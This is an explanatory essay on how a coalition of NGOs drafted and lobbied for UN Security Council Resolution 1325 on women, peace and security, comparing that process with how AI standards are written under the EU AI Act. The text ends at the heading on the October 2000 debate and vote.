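# How NGOs helped write UN Security Council Resolution 1325, and whether affected communities could help write AI standards the same way

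## What the Security Council and AI standards bodies do, and who may write their texts

On 31 October 2000 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1325, its first resolution on women, peace and security. The Council urged governments to bring more women into decisions about war and peace, and called for better protection of women and girls in armed conflict. A small coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) wrote the original draft, though it had no seat, vote or formal standing on the Council. Namibia, which held the Council's presidency that month, took up the draft, and all fifteen members voted for a version of it.

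AI standards bodies are very different from the Security Council. Their committees of national delegations agree on technical documents about how to build, test and manage AI systems. European law gives some of these documents considerable weight, but the people whom AI systems score, rank or watch seldom help write them. People without a vote have supplied the text for a powerful rule-making body at least once, with Resolution 1325. Could people affected by AI systems do the same for an AI standard, and what would it take?

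### The Council's members, votes and texts

The Security Council has primary responsibility within the UN for international peace and security. Under the United Nations Charter it has fifteen members, each with one vote. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia (which succeeded to the Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Every decision needs at least nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto a non-procedural decision by voting against it. The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains that a permanent member that dislikes a text but doesn't want to block it can abstain, and the text passes if nine members still support it.

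The presidency rotates every month. The president chairs the meetings, calls the votes and has some freedom to choose a subject for debate. Because the Council has fifteen members and elected members serve two years, each elected member presides once or at most twice. James Paul's *A Short History of the NGO Working Group* (2010) says that elected members tend to use the month to raise a broad theme, such as the protection of civilians, and that around 2000 they increasingly asked NGOs for advice on the theme and help with the accompanying resolution. Paul is well informed but also inclined to see NGO influence, because he ran Global Policy Forum, an NGO that monitored the Council, and chaired a forum of some thirty NGOs that met its ambassadors in private.

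The Council issues several kinds of document. Its rules of procedure recognise only the resolution, according to *In Hindsight* (2012) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation in New York that follows the Council's work. A presidential statement is an official Council document, issued by the president on behalf of all the members. A press statement is usually read out to journalists by the president, and the UN releases it with a note that it is not an official record. Members vote on resolutions, and a resolution can pass without the support of as many as six of them, provided none of them casts a veto. They do not vote on either kind of statement, which needs the agreement of all fifteen, so any one member, elected or permanent, can hold it up.

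The Council made its first pronouncement on women and peace and security on 8 March 2000, International Women's Day. The plan had apparently been to issue a presidential statement, but some members objected, and the president read out a less formal press statement instead. Seven months later, the Council cited the press statement in Resolution 1325 and repeated one of its recommendations, on specialised training in the protection and rights of women and children in conflict.

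The legal force of a Security Council decision depends more on its content than on the type of document that contains it, according to *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language*, an update to the standard handbook *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*. A sentence in which the Council "decides" or "demands" something has more force than one in which it "encourages" or "invites" it, and Resolution 1325 mostly uses the milder verbs.

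A Security Council resolution is grammatically one long sentence with the Council as its subject. In the unnumbered paragraphs of the preamble, the Council recalls earlier agreements, states principles and expresses concern. The numbered operative paragraphs that follow set out what the Council wants done and by whom. Resolution 1325 has ten preambular and eighteen operative paragraphs, according to *How and when has Security Council resolution 1325 (2000) on Women, Peace and Security …* (Hill, 2005). The preamble covers humanitarian law, human rights law and the Beijing Platform for Action, a programme on women's equality that 183 governments had negotiated by 1995. The operative part is much narrower. It deals with peacekeeping, peace agreements, refugee camps, the disarming of fighters and a study by the Secretary-General, all of which fell within what the Council already did. Hill stresses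 this gap, which matters to outside drafters because a principle they get into the preamble may have no corresponding action in the operative part.

### Who writes a Council resolution

The Security Council's rules assume that one or more members, or even a state not on the Council, will bring a draft, rather than the whole Council composing one together, as Sievers and Daws (2019) explain in *A historical overview of the "lead country" or "penholder" practice*. A state without a seat needs a Council member to request a vote on its draft. The rules give NGOs no right to submit a draft, but they also do not require members to write the drafts they submit themselves.

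From the 1970s until about 2003, it was often hard to tell who had written a draft. A member would give its text to the UN Secretariat, which typed it up and circulated it without a name, and at the adoption meeting the president usually cited only its document number. Resolution 1325 dates from this period. The practice presumably made it easier for outsiders to help with drafting, since nobody had to explain in public where the wording came from, but it has also made the origins of particular phrases harder to trace.

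Sievers and Daws cite Carne Ross, a British diplomat at the UN from 1997 to 2002, who described a "race" to circulate the first draft. The delegation that won chaired the experts' negotiations, and Ross thought only three or four delegations had the capacity to compete. A competent draft from someone else was therefore useful to a small elected member. Paul's *NGOs and the Security Council* reports that the Council's workload grew several times over in the 1990s, and that smaller missions, unable to keep up, went to NGOs for information and for policy ideas that did not come from the permanent members.

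The system has since become more rigid, and a "penholder" now leads on most subjects, writing the drafts and running the negotiations year after year. France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold or share the pen on 34 of the Council's 45 active agenda items, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026). The penholder circulates a "zero draft" for comment and revises it, usually through negotiations outside the Council's own rooms. When the penholder judges the text ready, the Secretariat issues it "in blue", a name that comes from an office copier with only blue ink, according to the United Nations' *How does a Security Council resolution get adopted?* A vote normally follows within a day. Security Council Report's list of the parties that penholders consult includes the country concerned, states that contribute troops, the UN's own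 departments, regional organisations and the UN's Peacebuilding Commission, but not NGOs.

### What NGOs may do at the UN, and the Arria-formula meeting

Article 71 of the UN Charter allows the Economic and Social Council to consult NGOs. An organisation with "consultative status" there may enter UN buildings, attend meetings, submit written statements and sometimes speak. Paul found that NGOs had official standing in only one other part of the UN, the Department of Public Information, and found no official text that provided for their relations with the Security Council. The founders of the UN had wanted the views of outsiders on labour or health, but governments regarded war and peace as their own business.

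Consultative status is hard to get. A committee of nineteen governments handles the applications. In January 2026 it had 618 to consider, including 381 left over from earlier sessions, according to CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee*. CIVICUS is a campaigning alliance with an interest in the matter, but it gives specific examples. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which works against caste discrimination, waited fifteen years for approval while India raised objections. At a later session in 2026, the committee approved 5% of waiting applicants, a record low according to ISHR's *UN NGO Committee resumed session*.

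At regular Security Council meetings in the 1990s, only delegations, senior government officials and UN officials could speak. In March 1992, a Croatian priest, Fra Joko Zovko, wanted to give Council members an eyewitness account of the violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador and then president of the Council, could find no formal way to arrange this, so he invited the members to meet the priest in the delegates' lounge. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meetings* (2020) traces the Arria-formula meeting to that occasion. One or more Council members convene such a meeting, outside the Council chamber, to hear people they think the other members should hear. It is not a meeting of the Council, normally leaves no record and cannot make decisions.

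For years the formula served mainly visiting presidents, ministers and UN officials. Paul writes that the permanent members wanted to keep it that way and resisted attempts by Chile and Portugal to bring in NGOs. Portugal won a hearing for the head of Amnesty International on 15 September 1997, but the permanent members then blocked any repeat for two and a half years. On 12 April 2000 the Netherlands convened a meeting with CARE, Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières on the protection of civilians. Canada, the Council's president that month, wanted a resolution on the same subject, so it had arranged the meeting and won over the permanent members. UN figures show only three Arria meetings with civil society between 1993 and 2000. If Paul's account of the first two is complete, the October 2000 meeting on women, peace and security was the third.

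Paul did not think NGOs gained very much. Once their briefings had become routine, the briefings grew shorter and fewer ambassadors came, and NGOs got more out of private talks with single delegations. Arria-formula meetings were almost always confidential for about twenty years, but since 2012 most have been open, and many are webcast. Sievers and Daws (2019), in *After several years of drift, is it time to rethink the "Arria-formula" …*, see drawbacks as well as benefits in this openness. They point out that speakers from a war zone who criticise a government or an armed group on camera may put colleagues and family at risk, so they tend to leave things out.

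### What a technical standard is, and how it acquires legal weight

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of doing something. The standard for A4 paper, for example, fixes the sheet at 210 by 297 millimetres, so paper from one firm fits a printer from another. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) quotes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which calls a standard "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". AI standards are seldom as precise as a paper size. Some define terms, while others describe how an organisation should manage risk or how to measure and test a system's performance.

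ISO and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations or committees, one per country, each with an equal vote. They share a committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which has published documents on AI terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. Fort notes that ISO and IEC do not set their own agenda and take up new work when members propose and approve it. They usually revise a standard only every five years or so, which is slow for AI. They also get part of their income from selling their documents, so readers must pay for most of them, whereas Security Council resolutions are free to read.

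Europe has its own pair of standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, the second of which covers electrical technology. Their members are also national organisations, and the same organisation often represents its country in both the European and the international body. The Danish standards body provides the secretariat for their joint AI committee, JTC 21. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 adopts international standards where they are suitable, including those of SC 42, and writes its own where European law or policy calls for something else.

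Standards are voluntary by default, but they gain legal weight when a lawmaker refers to them. The European Union does this systematically. Its product laws state in general terms what a product must achieve and leave the detail to standards. The EU AI Act of 2024 follows this pattern for "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to select staff. For example, it requires the data used to train such a system to be sufficiently representative for its purpose, but leaves it to a standard to specify whom the data must represent and how to measure that.

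The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular requirements of the law. JTC 21 drafts the standards, and the national standards bodies vote on them. A European standard made at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. If the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities start by assuming that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that complies in another way must show that its own method satisfies the law. This is more expensive and less certain, so most firms prefer to follow the standard.

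For decades such standards dealt mainly with health and safety. The AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. In *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed, what's next?*, Shaw (2024) argues that drafting committees therefore need people who know human rights law and how AI affects people in practice. Patricia Shaw worked in JTC 21 for Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, so she was arguing partly for a larger role for organisations like it. Her point is still hard to dispute, because an engineer can say how to calculate a hiring program's error rates for men and for women, but how large a difference is acceptable is not an engineering question.

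### Being consulted, drafting and voting

An affected community is a group of people who bear the consequences of a rule or system, whether or not they use it or have a say in it. Examples include women in a besieged town and job applicants whose CVs a program ranks before any human reads them. Outside drafting means writing proposed text for a body in which the drafters have no vote. Outside drafters need not belong to an affected community or speak for one. The coalition behind Resolution 1325, for example, worked in New York, away from the wars.

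People often use "participation" to mean being consulted, drafting or voting, without distinguishing them. A body that consults people asks for their information or opinions, then decides for itself whether and how to use them. Speakers at an Arria-formula meeting are consulted in this sense, however moving their evidence is. Drafters supply wording, which gives them an advantage because negotiators start from that text, and anyone who dislikes a phrase has to win the argument for changing it. Voters decide whether the finished text becomes a resolution or a standard.

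Members of the Security Council can vote on a text without having helped to draft it. According to Security Council Report, the Council's ten elected members have complained for years that France, Britain and the United States often agreed a draft with China and Russia before anyone else saw it. In JTC 21, an organisation such as Equinet can take part in the work as a "liaison", but only the national standards bodies can vote.

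Outsiders can draft text but cannot vote on it, so they need a sponsor, a voting member that presents the text as its own. In the Security Council in 2000, the sponsor then needed eight more votes, without a veto from any of the five permanent members. In a standards committee, the sponsor needs the agreement of other countries' standards bodies. Fort describes this process as industry-led, and Shaw observes that the largest technology companies have a commercial interest in every clause.

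## 1995 to summer 2000: how women's organisations got the subject before the Council

Governments adopted the Beijing Platform for Action in September 1995, at the UN's Fourth World Conference on Women. It covered twelve "critical areas of concern", including a new chapter on women and armed conflict. Naraghi-Anderlini (2001) writes in *Women, Peace and Security* that delegates added the chapter because early reports of deliberate attacks on women had alarmed them, and the war in Bosnia and the genocide in Rwanda were fresh in participants' minds. Sanam Naraghi-Anderlini worked for International Alert, a British conflict-prevention NGO, and later lobbied for Resolution 1325. Most accounts of these years come from participants like her, whose memories do not always agree.

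In the chapter, governments addressed the protection of women in war and in refugee camps, disarmament, and women's place in peace negotiations. Women from different wars had pressed for different things. In *The Grassroots Origins of Resolution 1325*, a 2025 IPI Global Observatory interview, Naraghi-Anderlini recalled a caucus of women from war zones at Beijing. The Israeli, Palestinian and Northern Irish women talked about getting into peace talks, while the Rwandan and Bosnian women talked about protection.

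The Platform was not legally binding, but it was a useful source of agreed language, meaning wording that governments have accepted in one document and so find hard to refuse in the next. In paragraph 141, for example, governments endorsed "an active and visible policy of mainstreaming a gender perspective" when dealing with armed conflict. This means that officials should work out how a decision will affect women and how it will affect men before they make it. The Security Council's members used the same phrase in a statement four and a half years later.

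### From a caucus in New York to a campaign in London

In 1998 the Commission on the Status of Women, a UN body in which governments review policy on women, debated what was holding up the armed conflict chapter. A group of NGOs at the session, the Women and Armed Conflict Caucus, began to think about taking the subject to the Security Council. This is the earliest mention of the idea in Carol Cohn's *Mainstreaming Gender in UN Security Policy*, a study that draws on interviews with activists. Cohn thanks Felicity Hill, who had set up a website on the resolution for one of the NGOs involved, for helping her gain access, so she saw the story largely from the coalition's side.

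International Alert came to the same idea in a different way. In 1996 and 1997 Ndéye Sowe, a Senegalese staff member in Burundi, helped start a programme that brought in women's groups, journalists and health workers from both sides of the Hutu–Tutsi divide. In 1998 the organisation held a conference in London with women from fifty war zones. Naraghi-Anderlini said the conference made her and her colleagues realise how completely women's experience of war was missing from international debate. They decided to start a campaign and argued about where to aim it. The Security Council was the main target, though she remembered that it "felt like shooting for the moon". The list also included the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

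The campaign was called *Women Building Peace: From the Village Council to the Negotiating Table*. International Alert launched it in May 1999 at the Hague Appeal for Peace, a large conference of peace activists, according to Isis International's *From the Vilage Council to the Negotiating Table*. WomenAction's *Women Building Peace* records that supporters sent postcards and signed a petition to Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, and that the organisers wanted at least 250,000 signatures. More important for the later resolution, International Alert consulted over 100 NGOs around the world about what women in war zones wanted to tell the Council.

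In the foreword to Naraghi-Anderlini's 2001 paper, her colleague Eugenia Piza-Lopez described the principle that the campaign would settle its issues and activities only after consulting contacts in every region, so that people affected by conflict would drive the agenda. A hundred NGOs is a lot for a small organisation to consult, but both the figure and the principle come from International Alert's own people, and neither gives much idea of how the staff chose among the answers. Women in war zones were consulted, and a London office condensed what they said into a few core messages. Naraghi-Anderlini felt she was speaking for women around the world when she lobbied diplomats, although how far the coalition represented them is debatable.

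### Why the Council, and not the General Assembly

Women's organisations already had experience working with the General Assembly and the UN's commissions on human rights, development and the status of women. Cohn reports that the NGOs discussed staying with the Assembly. That would have been easier, but the Council was where governments decided about wars and peacekeeping missions. "Gender mainstreaming" had been official UN policy since 1997, but nobody had made a concerted effort to apply it to security.

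The Assembly would probably have sent the subject to its Third Committee, which handles social, humanitarian and cultural questions. Cohn heard people at the UN call it the "ladies committee". A Third Committee text might have had stronger wording, but it would have left women's issues in the part of the UN where governments already expected them to be discussed.

Some Council members thought that was where they should stay. Selma Ashipala-Musavyi, Namibia's deputy ambassador at the time, told the United Nations twenty years later that when her delegation proposed the theme, colleagues responded with a minute's silence, then laughter, astonishment and "sophisticated ridicule", and that they felt the topic belonged in the Third Committee. Some of this was plainly condescension, but there was also a more respectable objection. Hill notes that governments often complain that the Council's debates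 on broad themes intrude on the work of other UN bodies.

But by 2000 the Council had weakened that objection itself by starting to adopt thematic resolutions, which address a type of problem rather than a particular country. It adopted resolutions on children and armed conflict in 1999 and August 2000, and on the protection of civilians in September 1999 and April 2000. It had also debated the spread of HIV/AIDS. Having treated all these as matters of peace and security, the Council could not easily explain why the situation of women was not one.

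Hill's account of how such a series usually develops helps explain why a first resolution was a realistic request. The Council begins by stating its concern in general terms and asking the Secretary-General to report on how the theme relates to its work. Later resolutions draw on the report and become more specific. The first three resolutions on children grew by about a page each time, and the Council eventually committed child protection advisers to monitor progress in peacekeeping missions. Members could therefore agree to a first resolution on women without committing to much, while the NGOs could hope for more later.

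The resolutions on children and civilians were an incomplete precedent, because in them the Council treated people mainly as victims who needed protection. Forced Migration Review's *The UN Security Council addresses women's role in peace*, by Maha Muna and Rachel Watson, who worked for one of the coalition's members, points out that the Council had mentioned women in the same way, under the general heading of civilian victims. The NGOs also wanted women to take part in peace negotiations, and a resolution about protecting children didn't help them argue for that. They needed something on participation from the Council itself, which they got in March 2000.

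### The statement of 8 March 2000

Bangladesh, represented by Ambassador Anwarul Karim Chowdhury, held the Council's presidency that month. On the morning of International Women's Day he spoke at a public event at UN headquarters, which the United Nations' *Special Event on 'Women Uniting for Peace' Held at Headquarters* (2000) records in detail. He told the audience that the Council was considering issuing its first press statement for the day. He also suggested that the Council encourage women's participation in peace agreements and consider holding a special meeting on women in armed conflict.

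Later in the same event, a representative of International Alert launched *Women Building Peace* for a UN audience and asked the Council for such a meeting. She also wanted women to make up half of all peace missions. It was probably not by chance that she and Chowdhury made the same request, although the record does not settle it.

The Council's members issued their statement that day, and WUNRN's *UN Security Council IWD Statement in 2000* (2011) reprints it. They recognised that peace is "inextricably linked" with equality between women and men, and affirmed that women's full involvement in preventing and resolving conflicts was essential to peace and security. They noted that women still had too small a part in decisions about conflict. They also called for "an active and visible policy of mainstreaming a gender perspective" in dealing with conflicts, the phrase that governments had accepted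 at Beijing.

Cohn found that participants considered the statement crucial because it let them argue that women and security belonged on the Council's agenda. The argument worked because all fifteen members had agreed to the text. A diplomat who wanted to send the NGOs to the Third Committee had to explain why his own government had just linked women's equality to peace. The statement also covered participation, which the precedents on children and civilians did not.

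The statement was still a small concession, because the members promised no meeting, resolution or report. Cohn calls it a presidential statement and writes that Chowdhury used it to call for the Council to examine gender, peace and security. It was a press statement, which is weaker, and Chowdhury called for a special meeting in his speech that morning, not in the agreed text. The Council also seems to have remembered the text as containing more than it did. The preamble to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1325 (2000)* (2000) attributes to it a recommendation on specialised training for peacekeepers, but the version that WUNRN reprinted mentions training only for refugee and displaced women.

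Timing helped the campaigners a great deal. A less interested Council president could have said nothing on International Women's Day. Hill counts Chowdhury and Patricia Durrant of Jamaica among several charismatic people then on the Council. Naraghi-Anderlini described the campaigners as "very tactical, opportunistic, and lucky".

### The NGO Working Group

The Commission on the Status of Women met in New York from 3 to 17 March to prepare Beijing +5, the five-year review of the Beijing Platform. Many of the NGOs that cared about the Platform's chapter on armed conflict were therefore in the city when the Council's members issued their statement. Cohn writes that at the end of the Commission's session a group of these NGOs formed the NGO Working Group on Women, Peace and Security to win a Council resolution.

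Other accounts put the founding in May 2000. An informal agreement in March and a formal start in May would explain the difference, but that is a guess. UN Women's *When Women Lead, Peace Follows* (2026) gives 1998, which is almost certainly wrong. The same passage also dates governments' creation of the Commission on the Status of Women to 1998, although the document elsewhere mentions the Commission's work in 1969. The error may come from confusing the Working Group with the caucus that first discussed the Council in 1998.

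The number of founders is uncertain too. Cohn names six:

- International Alert
- the Women's Caucus for Gender Justice
- Amnesty International
- the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children
- the Hague Appeal for Peace
- the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom

Forced Migration Review and Naraghi-Anderlini both leave out the Caucus. Their lists date from soon after the resolution and give either the members at the time of writing or the NGOs that worked for the resolution's adoption, so the Caucus may have helped to found the group and then dropped out or played little part. It would have been a useful founder because it already knew how to get wording past reluctant governments. At the 8 March event, Mary Robinson, the UN's human rights chief, had praised it for getting rape, sexual slavery and forced pregnancy into the statute of the International Criminal Court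 against intense opposition.

The Women's International League was an anti-war organisation, Amnesty worked on human rights, and the Women's Commission worked on refugees. None of these members was an organisation of women in one particular war, but they had staff who could spend months on Council work. Few women's groups in Burundi or Somalia could have afforded such staff.

Women's advocates inside the UN gave the NGOs little encouragement at first. By Cohn's account, these officials told them that the time was wrong and a resolution was not worth the effort, and joined in properly only once the NGOs had made some headway with governments. That may be a little unfair to UNIFEM, the UN women's fund, which International Alert had already presented on 8 March as a partner in *Women Building Peace*. But UNIFEM could well have helped with that campaign while doubting the value of a Council resolution.

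### The Windhoek seminar

Help came next from the UN's Department of Peacekeeping Operations, whose Lessons Learned Unit held a seminar on bringing a gender perspective into peace operations. The Namibian government hosted it in Windhoek from 29 to 31 May 2000. Ten years earlier, a UN mission had overseen Namibia's transition to independence from South Africa, and women had filled about 40% of that mission's substantive posts. Later missions had done worse. The one in Cambodia, for example, had no women at director level or above.

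*What Fueled the Far-Reaching Impact of the Windhoek Declaration* (Lahoud, 2020) is the fullest account of the seminar. Nina Lahoud, a UN lawyer then serving in Kosovo, was one of the 62 participants, 51 of whom were women. She is proud of the seminar and gives it a great deal of credit for Resolution 1325, but she kept her notes and describes the drafting in detail. The participants included former heads of UN missions, diplomats, military advisers, police inspectors and academics. NGOs and people from countries at war also took part, but most participants had first-hand knowledge of peacekeeping.

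The organisers had planned only to gather comments on a "Checklist and Suggestions" in a draft study. On the first day the participants decided they would rather write instructions than suggestions, and the chair, Margaret Anstee, the first woman to head a UN peacekeeping mission, agreed. The participants split into three working groups.

Elisabeth Rehn, a former Finnish defence minister who had headed the UN mission in Bosnia, led Lahoud's group. For each stage of a peacekeeping mission, from the ceasefire talks to the final evaluation, the group looked for an existing UN procedure to which it could add a requirement. After more than five hours the text was still not ready. Some members came back after dinner, and by the early hours only Rehn, Lahoud and the group's rapporteur were left.

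On the last morning the three groups merged their texts into the Namibia Plan of Action, with 38 measures under nine headings, and added a short statement of principle, the Windhoek Declaration. The plan recommended that every mission have a gender affairs unit with money, staff and access to the people in charge. It also recommended that the UN keep a database of qualified women, military and civilian, so that nobody could claim a lack of candidates, and that outside evaluators check how far missions had applied the policy, starting with East Timor and Kosovo.

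The participants then discussed how to get all this noticed in New York. Namibia was on the Security Council and would preside over it in October, as one speaker, Shaharyar Khan, had pointed out. Its foreign minister, Theo-Ben Gurirab, was president of the General Assembly. They agreed that the Namibian government should send both texts to the Secretary-General. Lahoud suggested using the covering letter to ask him to circulate them as an official document of the Council and the Assembly. Namibia's ambassador made this request on 12 July 2000.

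Delegations could easily have ignored a seminar report, and an NGO could not have put one into the Council's records. Because a member state submitted this one, it received a document number, S/2000/693. When the Council debated women, peace and security that October, the president could refer members to it by that number, as the UN Security Council's record shows. Resolution 1325 mentions both the Windhoek Declaration and the Namibia Plan of Action in its preamble.

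### Namibia and the summer of 2000

Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, then Namibia's Minister for Women's Affairs and Child Welfare, welcomed the participants to Windhoek. The press office of the United Nations (2000) gave her that title when she presented the seminar's results to journalists in New York on 8 June, and Lahoud gives the same post. In her 2025 interview, Naraghi-Anderlini remembered her as foreign minister and suggested that this was part of the reason for Namibia's support, but Nandi-Ndaitwah became foreign minister only in 2012. She became president in 2025.

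Namibia had other reasons to take an interest. According to the United Nations article that quotes Ashipala-Musavyi, the government had sought its Council seat partly to apply the principles of the Beijing conference. Women had taken part in the independence struggle as fighters, teachers and doctors, and had joined in the negotiations, so Namibian diplomats did not think of them only as victims. The article was written for an anniversary and may be flattering, but the government had adopted a national gender policy in 1997, well before any of the NGOs asked for its help.

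At the June press conference, Rehn expected resistance to the Windhoek proposals but thought they were concrete enough that governments would find them hard to dismiss. Resistance was strong at the General Assembly's special session on Beijing +5, held the same month. Naraghi-Anderlini writes that delegates fought bitterly over the armed conflict chapter, and that many people feared the review would end as "Beijing – 5". Some negotiators knew little about the subject. Others worried about sovereignty or did not want to treat crimes such as rape as war crimes. Delegates removed deadlines and benchmarks, and replaced "internally displaced" with the vaguer "displaced".

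The NGOs had already chosen the Council before the June session, which gave them little reason to regret their choice. The session's final document was weak, but it added to the agreed language, because governments again promised to ensure women's full participation at every level of decisions about preventing and resolving conflict.

In July UNIFEM and the Mwalimu Nyerere Foundation brought Burundian women together in Arusha, Tanzania, where peace talks on Burundi's civil war were under way. Nelson Mandela, who was helping to lead the talks, endorsed the women's recommendations. Many of their proposals went into the final accord, according to UN Women, which has since absorbed UNIFEM and so has some interest in the story. Lobbyists in New York could point to a current war in which women had contributed to the terms of peace.

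The Windhoek texts dealt with peacekeeping, but the coalition wanted a resolution that also covered peace negotiations, conflict prevention and recovery after conflict. Naraghi-Anderlini told IPI Global Observatory that the campaigners asked Namibia to add these subjects to the resolution it was seeking, and that Namibia agreed.

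## October 2000: how an NGO draft became Resolution 1325

In the summer of 2000 the NGO Working Group had a sponsor in Namibia, which would preside over the Security Council in October. It still needed a date for a debate, a text and nine votes. Felicity Hill, who ran the New York office of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, coordinated the coalition's work over the following months. Her 2005 master's thesis is the most detailed account of that work. She was describing her own campaign, but she says that dated internal emails would confirm her account. Cohn agrees with her on nearly everything, but Hill commented on an early draft of Cohn's study, so the two accounts are not really independent.

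### Lobbying fifteen governments

The coalition started with Namibia, Bangladesh, Jamaica and Canada, four Council members it expected to be sympathetic. At first it asked only for an open debate, a public Council meeting where governments without a seat may also speak and no decision is required. In a series of meetings and papers, the NGOs gave the four delegations reasons to hold one, along with talking points and recommendations to use with other diplomats.

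The NGOs did not approach the other eleven members until they knew that governments were discussing the idea among themselves. Then they visited all eleven, with a different argument for each. Waiting probably helped, because a diplomat can politely ignore an NGO's views but needs an opinion on something that Canada and Jamaica are already discussing.

The coalition needed votes from more than its supporters. Hill names the Netherlands as another active supporter and the United Kingdom as the only permanent member that backed the effort. That makes six likely votes, three short of the nine required, and any of the other four permanent members could have vetoed the text.

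Cohn adds that the campaigners had to learn the protocol for how and when to approach Council members. They also built contacts in the relevant government departments in members' capitals, which made sense because diplomats in New York usually act on instructions from home. On 2 October the coalition asked women's groups everywhere to help. Walker and Hill (2000), in *Historic UN Open Session on Women and Armed Conflict*, announced that the Council would hold its debate on 24 October, urged readers of the International Women's Tribune Centre's email bulletin to visit their foreign ministries and ask for a high-level expert to speak at it, and supplied six talking points.

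The coalition also spent money on publications, collecting 10 to 15 recent ones, many of them expensive, for each of the fifteen delegations. Hill writes that the NGOs knew nobody would read them. The NGOs wanted to show delegations that women and war was an established field of research, and they wrote summaries of the facts and arguments for people who didn't have time to read the originals.

The summaries seem to have worked better than the books. The NGOs opened their summaries with the point that women are not simply victims of armed conflict, and repeated it throughout. Hill heard the same point repeatedly in governments' speeches at the debate and credits the summaries. Diplomats could also have picked it up from the Windhoek seminar or the Council's own statement of 8 March, so her evidence is suggestive at best. But she also noticed that the speakers understood women as victims much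 better than as peacemakers, which one would expect of people repeating a point they had only recently learned.

According to Cohn, the coalition also passed on information from women's groups inside conflicts that diplomats understood poorly. Small delegations had few other ways to get it.

### The compendium of agreed language and the draft

The campaigners compiled a compendium of agreed language, meaning wording that governments had already accepted. Cohn writes that they searched UN documents going back to the organisation's beginnings. According to Hill, they extracted relevant passages from 45 treaties, resolutions and other texts. They gave the compendium to the Council's ambassadors, who could see that their governments had already committed themselves to the ideas in the proposed resolution, and often to the words.

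Hill explains the effect with a term from the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig, "rhetorical entrapment". Schimmelfennig used it to explain why the European Union admitted new members from the east even though some existing members saw little advantage for themselves. Those governments had talked for years about a Europe united by shared values, so they could not easily refuse countries that took them at their word. The NGOs did something similar when they asked why governments that had endorsed women's equality at Beijing and in many other places ignored it when they discussed war.

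This method can help only with what governments have said before. The coalition could find plenty of support for the principle that women should take part in peacemaking. It would have had more trouble finding a precedent for new obligations, such as an office, a budget or a deadline.

As soon as Namibia agreed to hold the debate during its presidency, the Working Group gave it a draft resolution. The NGOs wrote the draft in the usual form of a Council resolution, recalling the relevant earlier documents, and covered every policy issue they wanted the Council to address. Namibian diplomats could therefore start editing straight away. If the NGOs had sent a list of demands, somebody at Namibia's small mission would first have had to turn it into a resolution.

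Namibia edited the draft, consulted a broad range of experts, and used only parts of the NGOs' text. Hill says the coalition lost "significant areas" in the process.

### The Arria-formula meeting of 23 October

The day before the debate, Council members met the NGOs and four women from Africa and Central America under the Arria formula. Cohn names the women as Luz Mendez of Guatemala, Isha Dyfan of Sierra Leone, Faiza Jama Mohamed of Somalia and Inonge Mbikusita-Lewanika of Zambia. Hill (2002), in *NGOs as Partners*, lists Tanzania instead of Zambia. This looks like a mistake, because Cohn gives the speaker's name and Forced Migration Review also lists Zambia.

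Hill's article summarises three of the contributions. The Sierra Leonean speaker talked about the tens of thousands of babies that soldiers of ECOMOG, the West African peacekeeping force, had left behind, and the lack of services for women who had fought. The Guatemalan contribution was more hopeful. Women in Guatemala had taken part in the peace negotiations from the beginning and could point to results, though they still needed support to carry out the agreement.

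The Somali speaker described the harm to the UN and a local population when peacekeepers violate human rights, and asked for disciplinary measures and training. Forced Migration Review reports that she also said Somali clans do not treat women as full members, so women have no place in the meetings where clans decide on war or negotiate peace. Even so, when armed militias and robbers were attacking villages with impunity, one women's organisation raised money for the uniforms, food and salaries of a local police force, and then rebuilt the police station. The police gave people some protection. The example suited the coalition's purposes because it showed women who were in danger and were also doing something about it.

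The Working Group presented its own statement with thirty-two recommendations, many of them about appointing women to senior UN posts and including information on women in the Secretary-General's reports. It also reminded the Council of Article 26 of the UN Charter, which gives the Council a role in regulating armaments, and called militarism one of the root causes of war. The Council left both points out of the resolution.

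The four speakers were vetted before the meeting. According to Hill's 2002 article, a UN agency or department usually works with the host delegation to approve the list for meetings of this kind, and clears with Council members which countries the speakers will discuss. In October 2000, some proposed speakers came from countries on the Council's agenda, and members rejected them outright. Six days before the meeting, the NGO Working Group on Women and International Peace and Security had promised testimony from Sierra Leone and East Timor in *Council to Hold Historic Debate* (2000), but none of the four women who spoke was East Timorese. It is not clear whether a Council member objected or something else went wrong.

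The women the coalition brought were also less separate from it than they appeared. The same press release quotes Dyfan as a member of the Working Group. She had worked for twenty years to bring warring communities together in Sierra Leone, so she clearly knew the subject, but she spoke as both a witness and a campaigner. Zambia was not at war in 2000, although two of its neighbours, Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were.

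Hill found the format of such meetings frustrating. Some of the women had expected a discussion, but speakers read out prepared texts, had very little time to answer questions, and sometimes faced junior staff who did not want to engage. Speakers also had to decide how much to say about rape and torture by peacekeepers. A detailed account was essential evidence, but it could confirm a prejudice that women's NGOs were emotional and sensationalist.

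The meeting was still useful. PeaceWomen's *If Not Now, When* argues that government delegates can more easily refer to an NGO's points once Council members have heard them at an Arria-formula meeting, and that NGOs get to talk to the relevant diplomats before and afterwards. Cohn thinks the testimony gave men who rarely left New York a concrete sense of what war did to women and how women responded. But the testimony can't have changed the resolution's wording much, because Namibia had been working from a draft for weeks.

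### The debate and the vote

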